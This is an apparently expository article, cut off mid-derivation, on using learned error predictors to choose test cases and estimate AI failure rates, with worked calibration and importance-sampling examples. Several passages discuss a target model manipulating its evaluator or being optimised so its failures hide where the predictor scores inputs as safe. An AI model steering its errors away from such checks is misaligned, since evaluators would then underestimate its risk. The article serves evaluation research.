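# Using learned predictors of model error to choose test cases for AI evaluation

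## What an error predictor is and what it is used for

An error predictor is a machine-learning model that estimates how badly another model will do on an input before anyone has checked the answer. Developers and evaluators use these estimates to decide which inputs to check, because having an expert check a model's answer usually costs far more than generating it.

Collecting answers from a language model costs much less than hiring experts to write test cases or marking criteria. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected answers to 948 patients' questions from each of five models, for between $0.83 and $9.55 per model. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, by Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), clinicians wrote marking criteria for AI-written medical notes, and each set took 17.7 minutes on average and cost about $29.50. Physicians who wrote and reviewed the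 80 cases of *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical test, received about 11,000 yen per case for a planned hour of work. An oncologist's time can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026). A language model can do some of the marking, and Munnangi and Savage spent only $30.98 on 4,740 automatic judgements, but their automatic marker still needed a physician's written answer to compare each model's answer with.

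Agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools, are expensive even to run. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists costs of $64 to $2,270, most of them in the hundreds, for one pass over a software or research benchmark with recent models. The 21,730 agent runs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) cost about $40,000.

Suppose a hospital wants to test a model that answers yes-or-no medical questions. It has 1,000 questions but can pay experts to answer only 50 of them. (At Shah and colleagues' rate, 50 would cost about $1,500 and all 1,000 about $29,500.) The model under test is the *target model*, f. The 1,000 questions are the *pool*, and an expert's answer y to a question x is its *label*. The *loss*, ℓ(f(x), y), measures how bad the target's output is on one input; in a pass-or-fail test it is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The *risk* is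 the average loss over the inputs that matter, R = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], which in a pass-or-fail test is the failure rate. An *acquisition rule* determines which question to label next, based on predictions about the pool. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same set-up for language models, with N inputs in the pool and money for only M labels.

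### Three jobs for fifty labels

How the hospital should use its 50 labels depends on its goal. In *active learning*, it wants a better model, so it chooses the cases whose labels would improve the target most in training. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) describes the goal as the best model from the least data. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced the *active testing* framework, which leaves the target unchanged and chooses the cases whose labels give the most accurate estimate of its risk. In *failure search*, the hospital wants to find failures in as few trials as possible.

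Suppose the pool held four kinds of question and we already knew how often the target fails on each. The numbers below are invented.

| Kind of question | Number in pool | Chance of failure | Labels for training | Labels for measuring | Labels for finding failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 2% | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| Children's doses | 60 | 90% | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Rare diseases | 40 | 50% | 40 | 5 | 0 |
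| Experts split evenly | 100 | 50% | 0 | 12 | 0 |

For training, if the target gets children's doses wrong because it repeatedly applies the adult dose, ten corrected examples may be enough to fix the mistake. Each rare-disease question exposes a separate gap, so the hospital does best to label all forty. Any answer to a question in the last group will disagree with half of the experts, so the target has nothing to learn from that group.

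Measuring the failure rate requires labelling a very different set of fifty questions. More than half are routine questions, on which the target hardly ever fails. These make up four fifths of the pool, so a small error in their estimated failure rate greatly changes the estimated total. If 5% of them failed instead of 2%, there would be 24 more failures. The evenly split questions get twelve labels, compared with none for training, because they account for 50 of the 140 failures expected in the whole pool. Kossen and colleagues note more generally that active learning tends to avoid regions where the answers are noisy, but that those regions can be critical for active testing. When the labels are divided this way and the questions are drawn at random within each kind, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 3 percentage points, compared with about 5 for fifty questions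 drawn at random from the whole pool.

Because the hospital deliberately picked more hard questions than a random sample would contain, the plain average over those fifty labels would be near 27%, when the true rate is 14%. To correct for this, the hospital has to multiply each loss by an *importance weight*, a factor that adjusts for how much more or less likely the input was to be selected than in a random sample. Each label on a routine question then represents about 29 questions, and each label on a question about children's doses represents 12.

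A search for failures would use all fifty labels on children's doses and find about 45 failures, compared with about 7 from random choice. But all 45 would be the same mistake. This selection has poor *coverage*, the degree to which every kind of failure has a real chance of being tested, and a hospital that tested only these cases would miss the failures on rare diseases.

In practice the true failure rates are unknown, so the error predictor estimates one for each question. The acquisition rule, which determines how those estimates are used to select inputs, is a separate decision. Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, label the inputs with the highest predicted losses. Kossen and colleagues instead draw inputs at random with probability proportional to predicted loss, so inputs with low predicted loss still have some chance of selection.

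### What the predictor can see

*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "error predictor" and gives a simple recipe for making one. The evaluator runs the target on labelled inputs that it did not train on, records its loss on each, and fits a second model to predict the loss from the input. Fresh inputs matter because the target's losses on its own training data are misleadingly small. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) classifies such predictors by the information they receive. This is a sensible way to sort them because a predictor cannot learn a pattern that its inputs do not contain.

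The least informed kind uses only the target's own stated probabilities. If the target gives "yes" a probability of p, that implies an expected loss, called its *self-estimate*. For pass or fail, this is the smaller of p and 1 − p. For squared loss, (y − p)² with y equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no, it is p(1 − p). The self-estimate takes almost no extra computation once the target has run, but it is only as accurate as the target's probabilities. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two photographs that an image classifier labeled incorrectly, giving its wrong answers probabilities of 83% and 88%.

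A predictor can use more information if it has access to the target's internal activations. Yoo and Kweon's predictor, for example, is a small network attached to the target's hidden layers. An outside evaluator may not have the access this requires.

A *surrogate* is a separate model that stands in for the unknown correct answers. It assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible label, and the predicted loss is the average of the target's loss under those probabilities, Σ π(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y). If the target gives "yes" 95% and the surrogate gives it 60%, the target's own estimate of its chance of error is 5%, while the surrogate's is 40%. A surrogate is useful because of such differences, so Kossen and colleagues recommend one whose mistakes are unlike the target's. They also tried using the target as its own surrogate, which sometimes worked surprisingly well. More elaborate strategies always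 beat it, as expected, since the two models can never disagree. For large language models, Berrada and colleagues build the surrogate by putting a few labelled examples into the prompt of a model that can be smaller than the target. In one version, the surrogate also replaces the target during selection, so the evaluator runs the target only on the selected inputs. This version would be attractive where running the target is the main expense.

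An *assessor* is separate from the target and learns from recorded test results, often those of many models. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for assessors of language models. It allows an assessor to use the target's internal activations on the question but not the target's outputs, partly so that the target cannot manipulate the assessor through what it writes. Shi and colleagues accept the risk of manipulation. Their predictor learns from other agents' past runs, follows a new agent's run step by step, and stops it once the outcome looks clear. An agent's behaviour midway through a task is rich evidence about how the task will end, but the agent could use that behaviour to manipulate the predictor.

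Some predictors have information that the target never had. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a model that screens X-rays in a hospital that also holds the patient's history and a doctor's observations. The target cannot extract those facts from the image. A predictor that has them may therefore predict errors that the target's own probabilities cannot reveal.

### Missing knowledge and noisy answers

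A predicted loss can be high because the model lacks knowledge (*epistemic* uncertainty) or because the answers are random (*aleatoric* uncertainty). Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether the next coin toss will come up heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person who speaks no Swahili would give even odds on both questions. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but they could not learn from any source how the coin will land.

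Squared loss separates the two neatly. Let p be the probability that the target gives to one of the two answers, and q the true frequency of that answer. The expected loss is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is noise, which no model can remove, and the second is the target's own error. For a fair coin, p and q are both 1/2, so the expected loss is 1/4 + 0. For *kichwa*, which means "head", p is 1/2 and q is 1, so the expected loss is 0 + 1/4, the same total. Gollakota and colleagues point out that a prediction of 1/2 has a squared loss of 1/4 whatever the label is, so an error predictor can be right about the coin and still not help in choosing training data. If the coin is already known to be fair, the target learns nothing from the result of a toss. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) explains that a thousand tosses of an unfamiliar coin would show its bias,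 but the next toss would be as random as before.

Lahlou and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the noise from the predicted loss and treat the remainder as epistemic. The noise can be estimated by asking several experts the same question and measuring how far their answers spread, but using two experts per question would cut the hospital's fifty questions to twenty-five. Where no estimate is available, they use the whole predicted loss as a cautious upper estimate. This has little effect on a ranking if the noise is about equal across questions, but in medicine it may well not be. Shah and colleagues compared how two clinicians' criteria ranked the same set of notes and found median rank correlations between 0.38 and 0.57, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. (Canvas Medical, which makes the software they tested, funded the work.) Part of that disagreement arose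 because many notes were almost equally good, so it is only a rough guide to noise in the labels.

Houlsby and colleagues estimate the epistemic part without predicting the loss. They consider many versions of a model, all compatible with the labels so far, and look for inputs on which each version is confident but the versions contradict one another. Their score is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy measures uncertainty and equals one bit at even odds. On the coin, every version gives even odds, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. On *kichwa*, half of the versions are sure of "head" and half of "tail", so the score is 1 − 0 = 1. A rule that chose inputs by the entropy of the averaged prediction alone would rate the two questions equally and could use up the budget on coin tosses.

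A disagreement score also misses mistakes that all the versions share, because the versions then agree and the score is low. Lahlou and colleagues give this as a main reason for learning from observed errors, which reveal shared mistakes just as readily as other mistakes.

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on what information is available. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that anyone who had the full physical state of a coin in flight could predict its landing better than chance. What had counted as randomness would then count as missing knowledge. Similarly, the hospital's experts may disagree on a question only because it omits the patient's age. If so, adding the age to the question would help more than collecting another label.

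In all of these examples, the target has not been optimised against the predictor, and its failures lie wherever training happened to leave them. If the target's errors moved from children's doses to questions that the predictor rates as routine, all fifty trials of the failure search could miss them. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), raises the general worry that arguments from average-case behaviour give little assurance when an attacker can force a model into rare, unsafe states. There are therefore two questions to ask of any error predictor, and evidence on one does not settle the other. The first is whether it chooses tests better than random selection does with the same number of labels. The second is whether it still does so when the target has been optimised against it, through weights, outputs or inputs chosen to make the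 predictor misjudge.

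## Theory: when a second model can predict a model's loss

Training a separate error predictor is worth the labels only if it does better than the self-estimate, which takes almost no extra work to get from the target. Gollakota and colleagues proved that an error predictor can beat the self-estimate only if the target's probabilities are systematically wrong on some set of inputs that the predictor can identify. They also proved a converse, that given such a set, one can build a predictor that beats the self-estimate.

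### What an error predictor has to beat

The result applies to yes-or-no questions, where y is the correct answer (1 or 0) and p is the target's probability of yes. A loss is *proper* if reporting the true probability minimises its expected value. Squared loss is proper. For example, if yes is correct 60% of the time, a target that gives yes a probability of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.24, and any other probability gives a higher expected loss. Cross-entropy, which developers use to train most classifiers, is also proper.

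Let H(p) be the self-estimate: p(1 − p) for squared loss, as before, and the entropy of the target's prediction for cross-entropy. If an error predictor outputs e, its *advantage* over the self-estimate is

advantage = E[(ℓ − H(p))²] − E[(ℓ − e)²].

With squared loss, ℓ is the target's squared error on the answer, and the outer squares measure each estimate's error in predicting ℓ. A predictor that copies the self-estimate has an advantage of zero, and one that is less accurate than the self-estimate has a negative advantage.

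Suppose a target answers questions about two equally large groups of patients, A and B, and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 every time. In group A, "yes" is correct 90% of the time, so the average squared loss is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which equals the self-estimate. In group B, "yes" is correct 60% of the time, so the average loss is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, but the self-estimate is still 0.09. An error predictor given the patient's group can output 0.09 for A and 0.33 for B. Its advantage is zero in A and 0.24² = 0.0576 in B, which averages to 0.0288 across the two groups.

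Half of that advantage is available without knowing the group. Yes is correct on 75% of all the questions, so 0.9 is too high on average, and a predictor that receives only the target's probability could learn that 0.9 goes with an average loss of 0.21. The developer can remove this part by lowering every probability to 0.75. The target is then *calibrated*, meaning that when it gives an answer a probability of 75%, that answer is correct 75% of the time. But 0.75 is too low for A and too high for B, so a predictor with access to the group still has an advantage. That advantage disappears once the target gives 0.9 in A and 0.6 in B. The loss in B and the self-estimate in B are then both 0.24. (The earlier gap between them was also 0.24, by coincidence.)

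| Target's probability of "yes", A / B | Average loss, A / B | Self-estimate, A / B | Average loss overall | Best advantage without the group | Best advantage with the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.09 / 0.33 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.0144 | 0.0288 |
| 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.11 / 0.26 | 0.19 / 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.0056 |
| 0.9 / 0.6 | 0.09 / 0.24 | 0.09 / 0.24 | 0.165 | 0 | 0 |

### From an advantage to a miscalibrated group, and back

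The middle row of the table shows a common problem with calibration. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the example of a medical predictor that is calibrated over the general population but not for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the average much. *Multicalibration* is stricter and requires the target's probabilities to be right on average within every subgroup that a given class of tests can pick out. Each test c gives every input a weight between −1 and 1, and the target's multicalibration error is the largest value of |E[(y − p) c]| over the tests in the class. For the original target, a test that gives weight 1 to group B and 0 to group A yields ½ × |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.15.

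An identity that holds for every proper loss connects such tests to error prediction:

ℓ(y, p) = H(p) + (y − p) H′(p).

Here H′(p) is the slope of H, which equals the loss when the answer is yes minus the loss when it is no. For squared loss it is 1 − 2p. In group B the identity gives an average loss of 0.09 + (0.6 − 0.9)(1 − 1.8) = 0.33, as before. The self-estimate's error about the loss, ℓ − H(p), is therefore the target's error about the answer, y − p, multiplied by H′(p), which depends only on p, so a model that can predict one of these errors can predict the other.

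To get from an advantage to a miscalibrated group, let d be the error predictor's output minus the self-estimate. Expanding the squares in the definition gives

advantage = 2E[d (ℓ − H(p))] − E[d²].

The last term can only reduce the advantage. So if the advantage is α, E[d (ℓ − H(p))] is at least α/2, and by the identity it equals E[d H′(p) (y − p)]. The product d H′(p) is therefore a test that reveals a multicalibration error of at least α/2. In the example, d is 0 in A and 0.24 in B, and the test yields 0.0288, twice the guaranteed minimum. An evaluator with a good error predictor can find the miscalibrated inputs by looking at where the predictor's output differs from the self-estimate.

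For the reverse direction, suppose a test of the form d H′(p) reveals an error of β. Adding βd to the self-estimate gives a new error predictor whose advantage, by the same expansion, is at least 2β² − β² = β². If d is 1 in group B and 0 in group A, then β is 0.12 and the new predictor outputs 0.21 for group B. Its advantage is 0.0216, above the guaranteed minimum of 0.0144. This predictor is not the best possible, but it is better than the target's own estimate.

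For a class F of error predictors, the theorem combines the two directions:

½ × (best advantage in F) ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(best advantage in F′).

The members of F generate the tests by the recipe above, and F′ is F plus blends of its members and the self-estimate. The square root makes the guarantee weak when the multicalibration error is small. For example, an error of 0.1 guarantees an advantage of only 0.01.

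Gollakota and colleagues suggest using this as an audit that takes little compute. An evaluator trains an ordinary regression model to predict the target's loss and checks whether its predictions are more accurate than the target's own estimate. If they are, the target's probabilities need fixing, and the difference between the two estimates indicates where.

A failed audit is harder to interpret because the evaluator may have had too few labels. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that learning a predictor with multicalibration error ε can take about 1/ε³ labelled examples, compared with about 1/ε² for calibration alone. For an error of 0.05, that is 8,000 labels instead of 400, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. About 1/ε² is enough when the groups are few and fixed, like A and B. With fifty labels, half of them in group B, the hospital would estimate the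 rate of correct yes answers in that group with a standard error of about 0.1. It would probably notice that a prediction of 0.9 is wrong when the true rate is 0.6, but it would be very unlikely to find an error of 0.05 in one of many overlapping groups.

Computation can also be an obstacle. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) proves that, for some classes of tests, computing the multicalibration error of an existing predictor is harder than training a new, multicalibrated one. The proof uses a different error measure from that of Gollakota and colleagues, so it does not directly show that their audit is hard. Still, an evaluator who trains one regression model and finds no advantage might find one with a different model or more labels.

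### What extra information adds

The theorem applies separately to each level of access a predictor may have. If a *prediction-only* predictor, which receives just p, beats the self-estimate, the target is not calibrated. If an *input-aware* predictor, which also receives the input, beats the self-estimate, the target is not multicalibrated for tests on the input. A *representation-aware* predictor also receives further features, and its advantage reveals errors that only tests using those features can detect.

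Those features may be internal, such as the activations of the target's last layers, or external, such as a doctor's notes. An error predictor with enough computing power could recompute the internal features from the input, so they mainly help predictors that are much smaller than the target. External features, like the patient's history in the X-ray example, can give a predictor an advantage even if the target is multicalibrated for every test on the image.

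Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a similar effect with a language model. They studied a score for how likely each answer from the model Qwen3-8B is to be correct. This score is the target in the theorem, since its probabilities are the ones under test. They first calibrated the score within each topic. On computer-security questions where the score was between 70% and 80%, it averaged 76.1%, close to the actual accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% when the model's written reasoning considered several plausible answers and 90.6% on the remaining questions, even though the average score was about 76% in both groups.

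Tests on the topic alone cannot separate these groups. Fedorova and colleagues added features of the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim, and corrected the score for those as well. On four question-answering benchmarks, this reduced the score's average squared loss by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with correcting for topic alone. They never used the score to train Qwen3-8B, so training did not push the model's reasoning to change in ways that would influence the score. The gain might disappear if a developer did train a model against the score.

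### Experiments on ordinary targets

Gollakota and colleagues used two public datasets, one about credit defaults and one about bank marketing, to test how closely advantage follows miscalibration. They trained six kinds of target: naive Bayes, support vector machines, decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and small neural networks. For each target they trained four kinds of error predictor, all given the input and the target's probability. They measured each target's calibration error in subgroups defined by features such as occupation, education and gender, with 13 subgroups in one dataset and 15 in the other, and took the largest error as the target's multicalibration error.

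Every kind of error predictor had a larger advantage on targets with a higher multicalibration error. The paper shows this in plots and gives no correlation coefficient. Within the poorly calibrated targets (naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees), the advantage was also larger in the subgroups where calibration was worse. For the other three targets the advantage was negligible in every subgroup, so using labels to train a second model would have gained almost nothing. The subgroups were picked by hand and differ from the tests in the theorem, so the experiment suggests that the link also holds for groups that people care about.

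*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) reports a similar experiment on image classifiers, using pass-or-fail loss and a small error predictor that received the activations of the target's last hidden layer. The experiment tracked how the advantage changed during training. For ordinary classifiers, it hardly changed on CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) but grew substantially on CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds) and StanfordCars (196 models of car). Dividing each classifier's raw scores by a constant, a standard way to improve calibration, did not prevent this growth. That fits the theorem, since a single constant cannot correct groups that err in opposite directions. When the target was an average of five networks, the advantage stayed close to its starting value on all three datasets. The plots show only changes since the first pass through the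 training data, so they do not establish that the advantage was zero.

In both experiments, the developers trained the targets in the usual way and fitted the error predictors to the results. Neither experiment shows what happens when a target is optimised against the predictor.

### Where miscalibration leaves no trace in the loss

The factor H′(p) in the identity is zero wherever the loss is the same for both answers. Gollakota and colleagues call such a point a blind spot. For squared loss, it is at p = 1/2, as with the coin toss. If the target gave "yes" a probability of 0.5 on every question about groups A and B, its loss and self-estimate would both be 0.25 everywhere, so no error predictor could have an advantage, even though "yes" is correct 90% of the time in A. The target's average loss would also rise from 0.21 to 0.25.

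Miscalibration near the blind spot produces only a small gap between the loss and the self-estimate. If the target gives a probability of 0.6 in group A, where the right value is 0.9, the loss is 0.18 and the self-estimate is 0.24, a gap of 0.06. The original target's probability in group B was also off by 0.3, but it was further from the blind spot, so the gap was 0.24.

Gollakota and colleagues propose auditing with several proper losses that have different blind spots. For example, adding 0.5 to the squared loss whenever the correct answer is yes keeps the loss proper and moves the blind spot to 0.75. For the target that always gives 0.5, the self-estimate is now 0.50 in both groups, but the average loss is 0.70 in A and 0.55 in B, so an error predictor again has an advantage. Pass-or-fail loss is less affected because, if the target answers with whichever option it considers more likely,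 H′(p) is 1 or −1 everywhere except at exactly 1/2.

### Training until the advantage is gone

Gollakota and colleagues apply the theorem to classifiers with an attached loss-prediction network, like Yoo and Kweon's. At the end of training, either the attached network is hardly better than the self-estimate, which is the result a developer should hope for, or it exposes miscalibration that the developer could still fix. The researchers compare this to a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces artificial images and a discriminator is trained to tell them from real ones. Ideally, the discriminator can no longer tell them apart by the end of training, but until then its successes help improve the generator.

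When a developer trains a target until the error predictor has no advantage, the training may simply have corrected the target's probabilities, as in the last row of the table. The target's answers can stay the same. The corrected target still assigns yes the higher probability on every question, and it is still wrong on 40% of group B. An evaluator can now find those failures without a second model by using the self-estimate, which is 0.24 in group B and 0.09 in group A.

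This reading depends on retraining the error predictor whenever the target changes, as developers do with a discriminator, because the theorem is about the best predictor in the class for the current target. Suppose the developer instead trains the error predictor only once, on the original target, so that it always outputs 0.09 for group A and 0.33 for group B. The developer then adjusts the target until this frozen predictor has no advantage. A target that gives 0.6 on every question would pass. Its losses are 0.18 in A and 0.24 in B, so the frozen predictor is off by 0.09 in both groups and does worse than the self-estimate. But the adjustment has only moved the target's error of 0.3 from group B to group A, and the average loss is still 0.21. A retrained predictor would have an advantage again, though a small one (0.0018) because 0.6 is close to the blind spot.

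Even with retraining, the theorem covers only yes-or-no labels, although Gollakota and colleagues expect many of the results to extend to more classes. A model that writes free text often gives no probability that its answer is correct, so an evaluator has to construct one, as Fedorova and colleagues did, before comparing a loss predictor with the model's own estimate of its loss.

The theorem also assumes a fixed distribution of inputs and averages over it. A predictor's advantage on last year's patients may not hold for this year's, and errors on a rare group barely affect the average. If only one question in a thousand came from group B, the original target's error there would produce an advantage of less than 0.0001. A hospital could ignore that error when measuring its overall failure rate, but not when searching for rare failures.

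Finally, the guarantee covers only miscalibration that the chosen class of predictors can detect. If the target's errors depend on a feature that no predictor in the class can compute, the best advantage can be zero even when the errors are large. Ordinary training might produce such errors by accident, and optimising the target against the predictor could produce them systematically. In the second case, an evaluator needs a rule for selecting tests that works even when the errors are in the worst possible place.

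## Theory: estimating a model's error from tests that were not chosen at random

When an evaluator uses an error predictor to select hard tests, importance weights keep the estimated risk from being too high. The weighted estimate is correct on average over many repetitions of the evaluation, even if the predictor makes mistakes, as long as every test has some chance of being selected. But an evaluator usually runs the evaluation only once, and if the predictor misses a group of failures, the estimate can be too low in nearly every run.

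In this example, a pool of 1,000 tests contains 50 hard tests and 950 easy ones. The target fails each hard test with probability 0.4 and each easy test with probability 0.01. The expected number of failures is 20 + 9.5 = 29.5, so the risk is 2.95%. Each test's outcome is partly random, as when an agent succeeds at a task on one attempt and fails on the next. The evaluator can obtain 50 labels and draws tests with replacement to keep the algebra short, so the same test can come up twice.

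### Weighting the losses

Suppose a quarter of the draws go to the hard tests, which make up a twentieth of the pool. The plain average of the losses will then be about 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 10.75%, more than three times the true risk.

Let q_i be the probability of drawing test i from the N tests in the pool, and ℓ_i its loss. The evaluator multiplies each observed loss by the weight 1/(N q_i) and averages the results over the M draws. The expected value of each term is

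Σ q_i × ℓ_i / (N q_i) = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i = R.

The probabilities cancel, so the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions approaches the risk, however the evaluator chose the q_i. In the example, the evaluator draws each hard test five times as often as random sampling would and gives it a weight of 0.2, while each easy test gets a weight of 1.27. The hard tests then contribute 2 percentage points to the estimate and the easy ones 0.95.

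The cancellation fails for any test with q_i = 0. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that leaving tests out lowers the expected estimate by exactly those tests' share of the risk. An evaluator who drew only the 50 hard tests would get an estimate of 2% on average. Rules that always label the highest-scoring input have this problem. The evaluator can fix it by ignoring the rule with some small probability and picking a test at random.

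Farquhar and colleagues also looked at 15 highly cited papers on active learning for images. Only two mentioned the bias, and neither corrected it. Leaving it uncorrected may do little harm in training, because the bias can partly offset overfitting. This benefit doesn't apply when measuring a finished model, because the measurement involves no overfitting.

### The best sampling rule

Since every choice of q without zeros is unbiased, the evaluator can choose the one with the lowest variance. For draws with replacement, the variance of the weighted estimate is

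(1/M) × [(1/N²) Σ E[ℓ_i²] / q_i − R²].

Only the sum depends on q. We minimise it, while keeping the q_i adding up to 1, by setting its derivative with respect to each q_i equal to the same constant. That makes E[ℓ_i²]/q_i² equal for all tests, so q_i must be proportional to √E[ℓ_i²]. The *Supplementary Appendix to Optimal sampling in unbiased active learning* gives this proof for a finite pool. *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (Chen and Choe, 2017) derives the same rule for simulators with random output, such as those engineers use to estimate how often a wind turbine will fail.

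If outcomes are fixed and known, √E[ℓ_i²] equals ℓ_i, and the best rule samples in proportion to the loss. Every draw then contributes ℓ_i/(N q_i) = R, so one label gives R exactly. An evaluator who knew all the losses could compute R without sampling, but this case shows what a predictor should aim for if it can foresee outcomes almost perfectly.

A pass-or-fail loss is 0 or 1, so it equals its own square. If outcomes are random given the input, E[ℓ_i²] is therefore the failure probability f_i, and the best rule samples in proportion to √f_i. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) uses this rule with learned predictions of when an agent will fail. In the example, the model is 40 times as likely to fail a hard test as an easy one, but the rule draws each hard test only about 6.3 times as often. Almost exactly a quarter of the draws then go to the hard tests, as assumed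 above.

With 50 random draws, the standard error is √(0.0295 × 0.9705 / 50), or about 2.4 percentage points. Under the best rule, the sum in the variance becomes the square of the average of √f_i, which is (50 × 0.632 + 950 × 0.1)/1,000 = 0.1266. The standard error is then √((0.1266² − 0.0295²)/50), or about 1.7 points. Random sampling would need about 94 labels to reach the same standard error.

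Sampling in proportion to f_i itself, without the square root, has a standard error of 2.4 points, the same as random sampling. It does no better because easy tests are drawn so rarely that each has a weight of 2.95, and each failure on one adds 5.9 points to the estimate. For any pass-or-fail test with random outcomes, random sampling and sampling in proportion to f_i have the same variance, and the square-root rule lies halfway between them. In 2021, Kossen and colleagues recommended sampling in proportion to expected loss as the best an evaluator could do, but this is optimal only when the input nearly determines the loss. The square root is also the right choice when the answers are fixed but the evaluator has only probabilities for them, because minimising the expected variance leads to the same calculation.

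Choosing hard tests also helps when failures are rare. Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, point out that small samples often contain no failures, and the usual confidence interval then shrinks to a single point at zero. In the example, this happens in 22% of random samples but only 0.3% of samples drawn by the best rule.

To estimate the f_i, Chen and Choe use part of the budget to label a pilot sample, fit a model to it, and use the model to choose the remaining inputs. The pilot has to be large enough to give a good selection rule while leaving enough labels to use it. They find that when the model has the right form, the pilot should grow in proportion to the two-thirds power of the budget. For a budget of 50 labels, that would be about 14, ignoring constants. In the example, about two thirds of random pilots of that size would contain no failures to learn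 from.

### When the predictor overlooks a group of failures

Now suppose that the target always fails on 20 of the 950 easy tests, but the predictor gives each of them a failure probability of 0.0001. The expected number of failures is 20 from the hard tests, 9.3 from the other easy tests and 20 from the overlooked ones, so the risk is 4.93%.

Under the square-root rule, a hard test has a score of 0.632, an ordinary easy test 0.1 and an overlooked test 0.01. The scores add up to 124.8, of which the 20 overlooked tests account for 0.2. Each draw therefore has a 0.16% chance of selecting an overlooked test, and the chance that all 50 draws miss them is 0.9984⁵⁰, or about 92%. In runs that miss them, the estimate averages 2.9% with a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is close to what it would be if the 20 failures did not exist.

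The other 8% of runs overestimate the error. An overlooked test has a weight of about 12.5, so sampling just one adds 25 percentage points to the estimate. The estimates from these runs average nearly 29%. The average over all runs is 4.93%, as the theory predicts, but hardly any single run produces an estimate near that.

Random sampling misses all 20 in only 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, of runs. A possible safeguard is to draw some tests uniformly and the rest by the rule. Each test's weight is then based on its combined probability of being drawn. If half the draws are uniform, no weight can exceed 2, and the estimate remains unbiased.

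| How the evaluator draws 50 tests | Standard error if the predictor is right | Runs that miss all 20 overlooked tests | Standard error with the overlooked tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.4 points | 36% | 3.1 points |
| Square-root rule | 1.7 points | 92% | 7.2 points |
| Square-root rule with a floor of 0.2 times uniform | 1.7 points | 82% | 4.8 points |
| Half uniform, half square-root rule | 1.8 points | 58% | 3.2 points |

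The half-and-half mixture raises the standard error by only 0.1 points when the predictor is right and avoids most of the damage when it is wrong. Even with the mixture, 58% of runs miss every overlooked test and give an estimate of about 3%. The third row uses the floor from Kossen and colleagues' experiments, which kept each test's probability to at least a fifth of its value under random sampling. This floor limits the weights to about 5, but at this budget it hardly changes the chance of a miss.

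Adding labels helps much more if part of the sample is drawn uniformly. With 500 draws from a larger pool of the same make-up, the pure square-root rule still draws none of the overlooked tests in about 45% of runs, compared with 0.4% for the half-and-half mixture. When the square-root rule misses them all, the usual 95% interval would be about 1.9% to 4.0%, which excludes the true risk.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same weakness. If the predictor underestimates some failures, the estimate has high variance and will often be too low when the sample is limited. They propose running random tests in parallel and using the random estimate if it finds at least several failures, which at most doubles the number of tests. They also replace the square root with an adjustable power of f_i. A smaller power suits a predictor that underestimates failures, because it brings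 the sampling rule closer to random sampling.

Sawade and colleagues saw this problem in an experiment on spam and handwritten digits, using the target's own probabilities as the predictor. One kind of target, naive Bayes, was extremely confident in several of its wrong answers, so their rule rarely selected those inputs, and random sampling gave more accurate estimates. This happened even though their rule has a partial safeguard. They divide the weighted losses by the sum of the weights instead of by M, which introduces a small bias that shrinks quickly as labels accumulate. The best rule for that estimator selects each test with probability proportional to √E[(ℓ_i − R)²], which stays above zero even for a test that is sure to pass. In the example, this rule would still miss the overlooked tests in 78% of runs.

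The arithmetic is the same whether the 20 failures arose by accident or because someone optimised the target against the predictor. But only such optimisation gives us a reason to expect failures exactly where the predictor's scores are lowest.

### Drawing each test only once: LURE

Paying for the same label twice is wasteful when the answer is fixed, so evaluators normally draw without replacement. The simple weights no longer work then, because a test that has already come up cannot come up again. Farquhar and colleagues solve this in two steps. At draw m, the evaluator already knows the losses of the m − 1 earlier tests and needs to estimate only the total for the rest. So each draw yields its own unbiased estimate of the pool's risk:

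a_m = ℓ_m / (N q_m) + (1/N) × (sum of the earlier losses).

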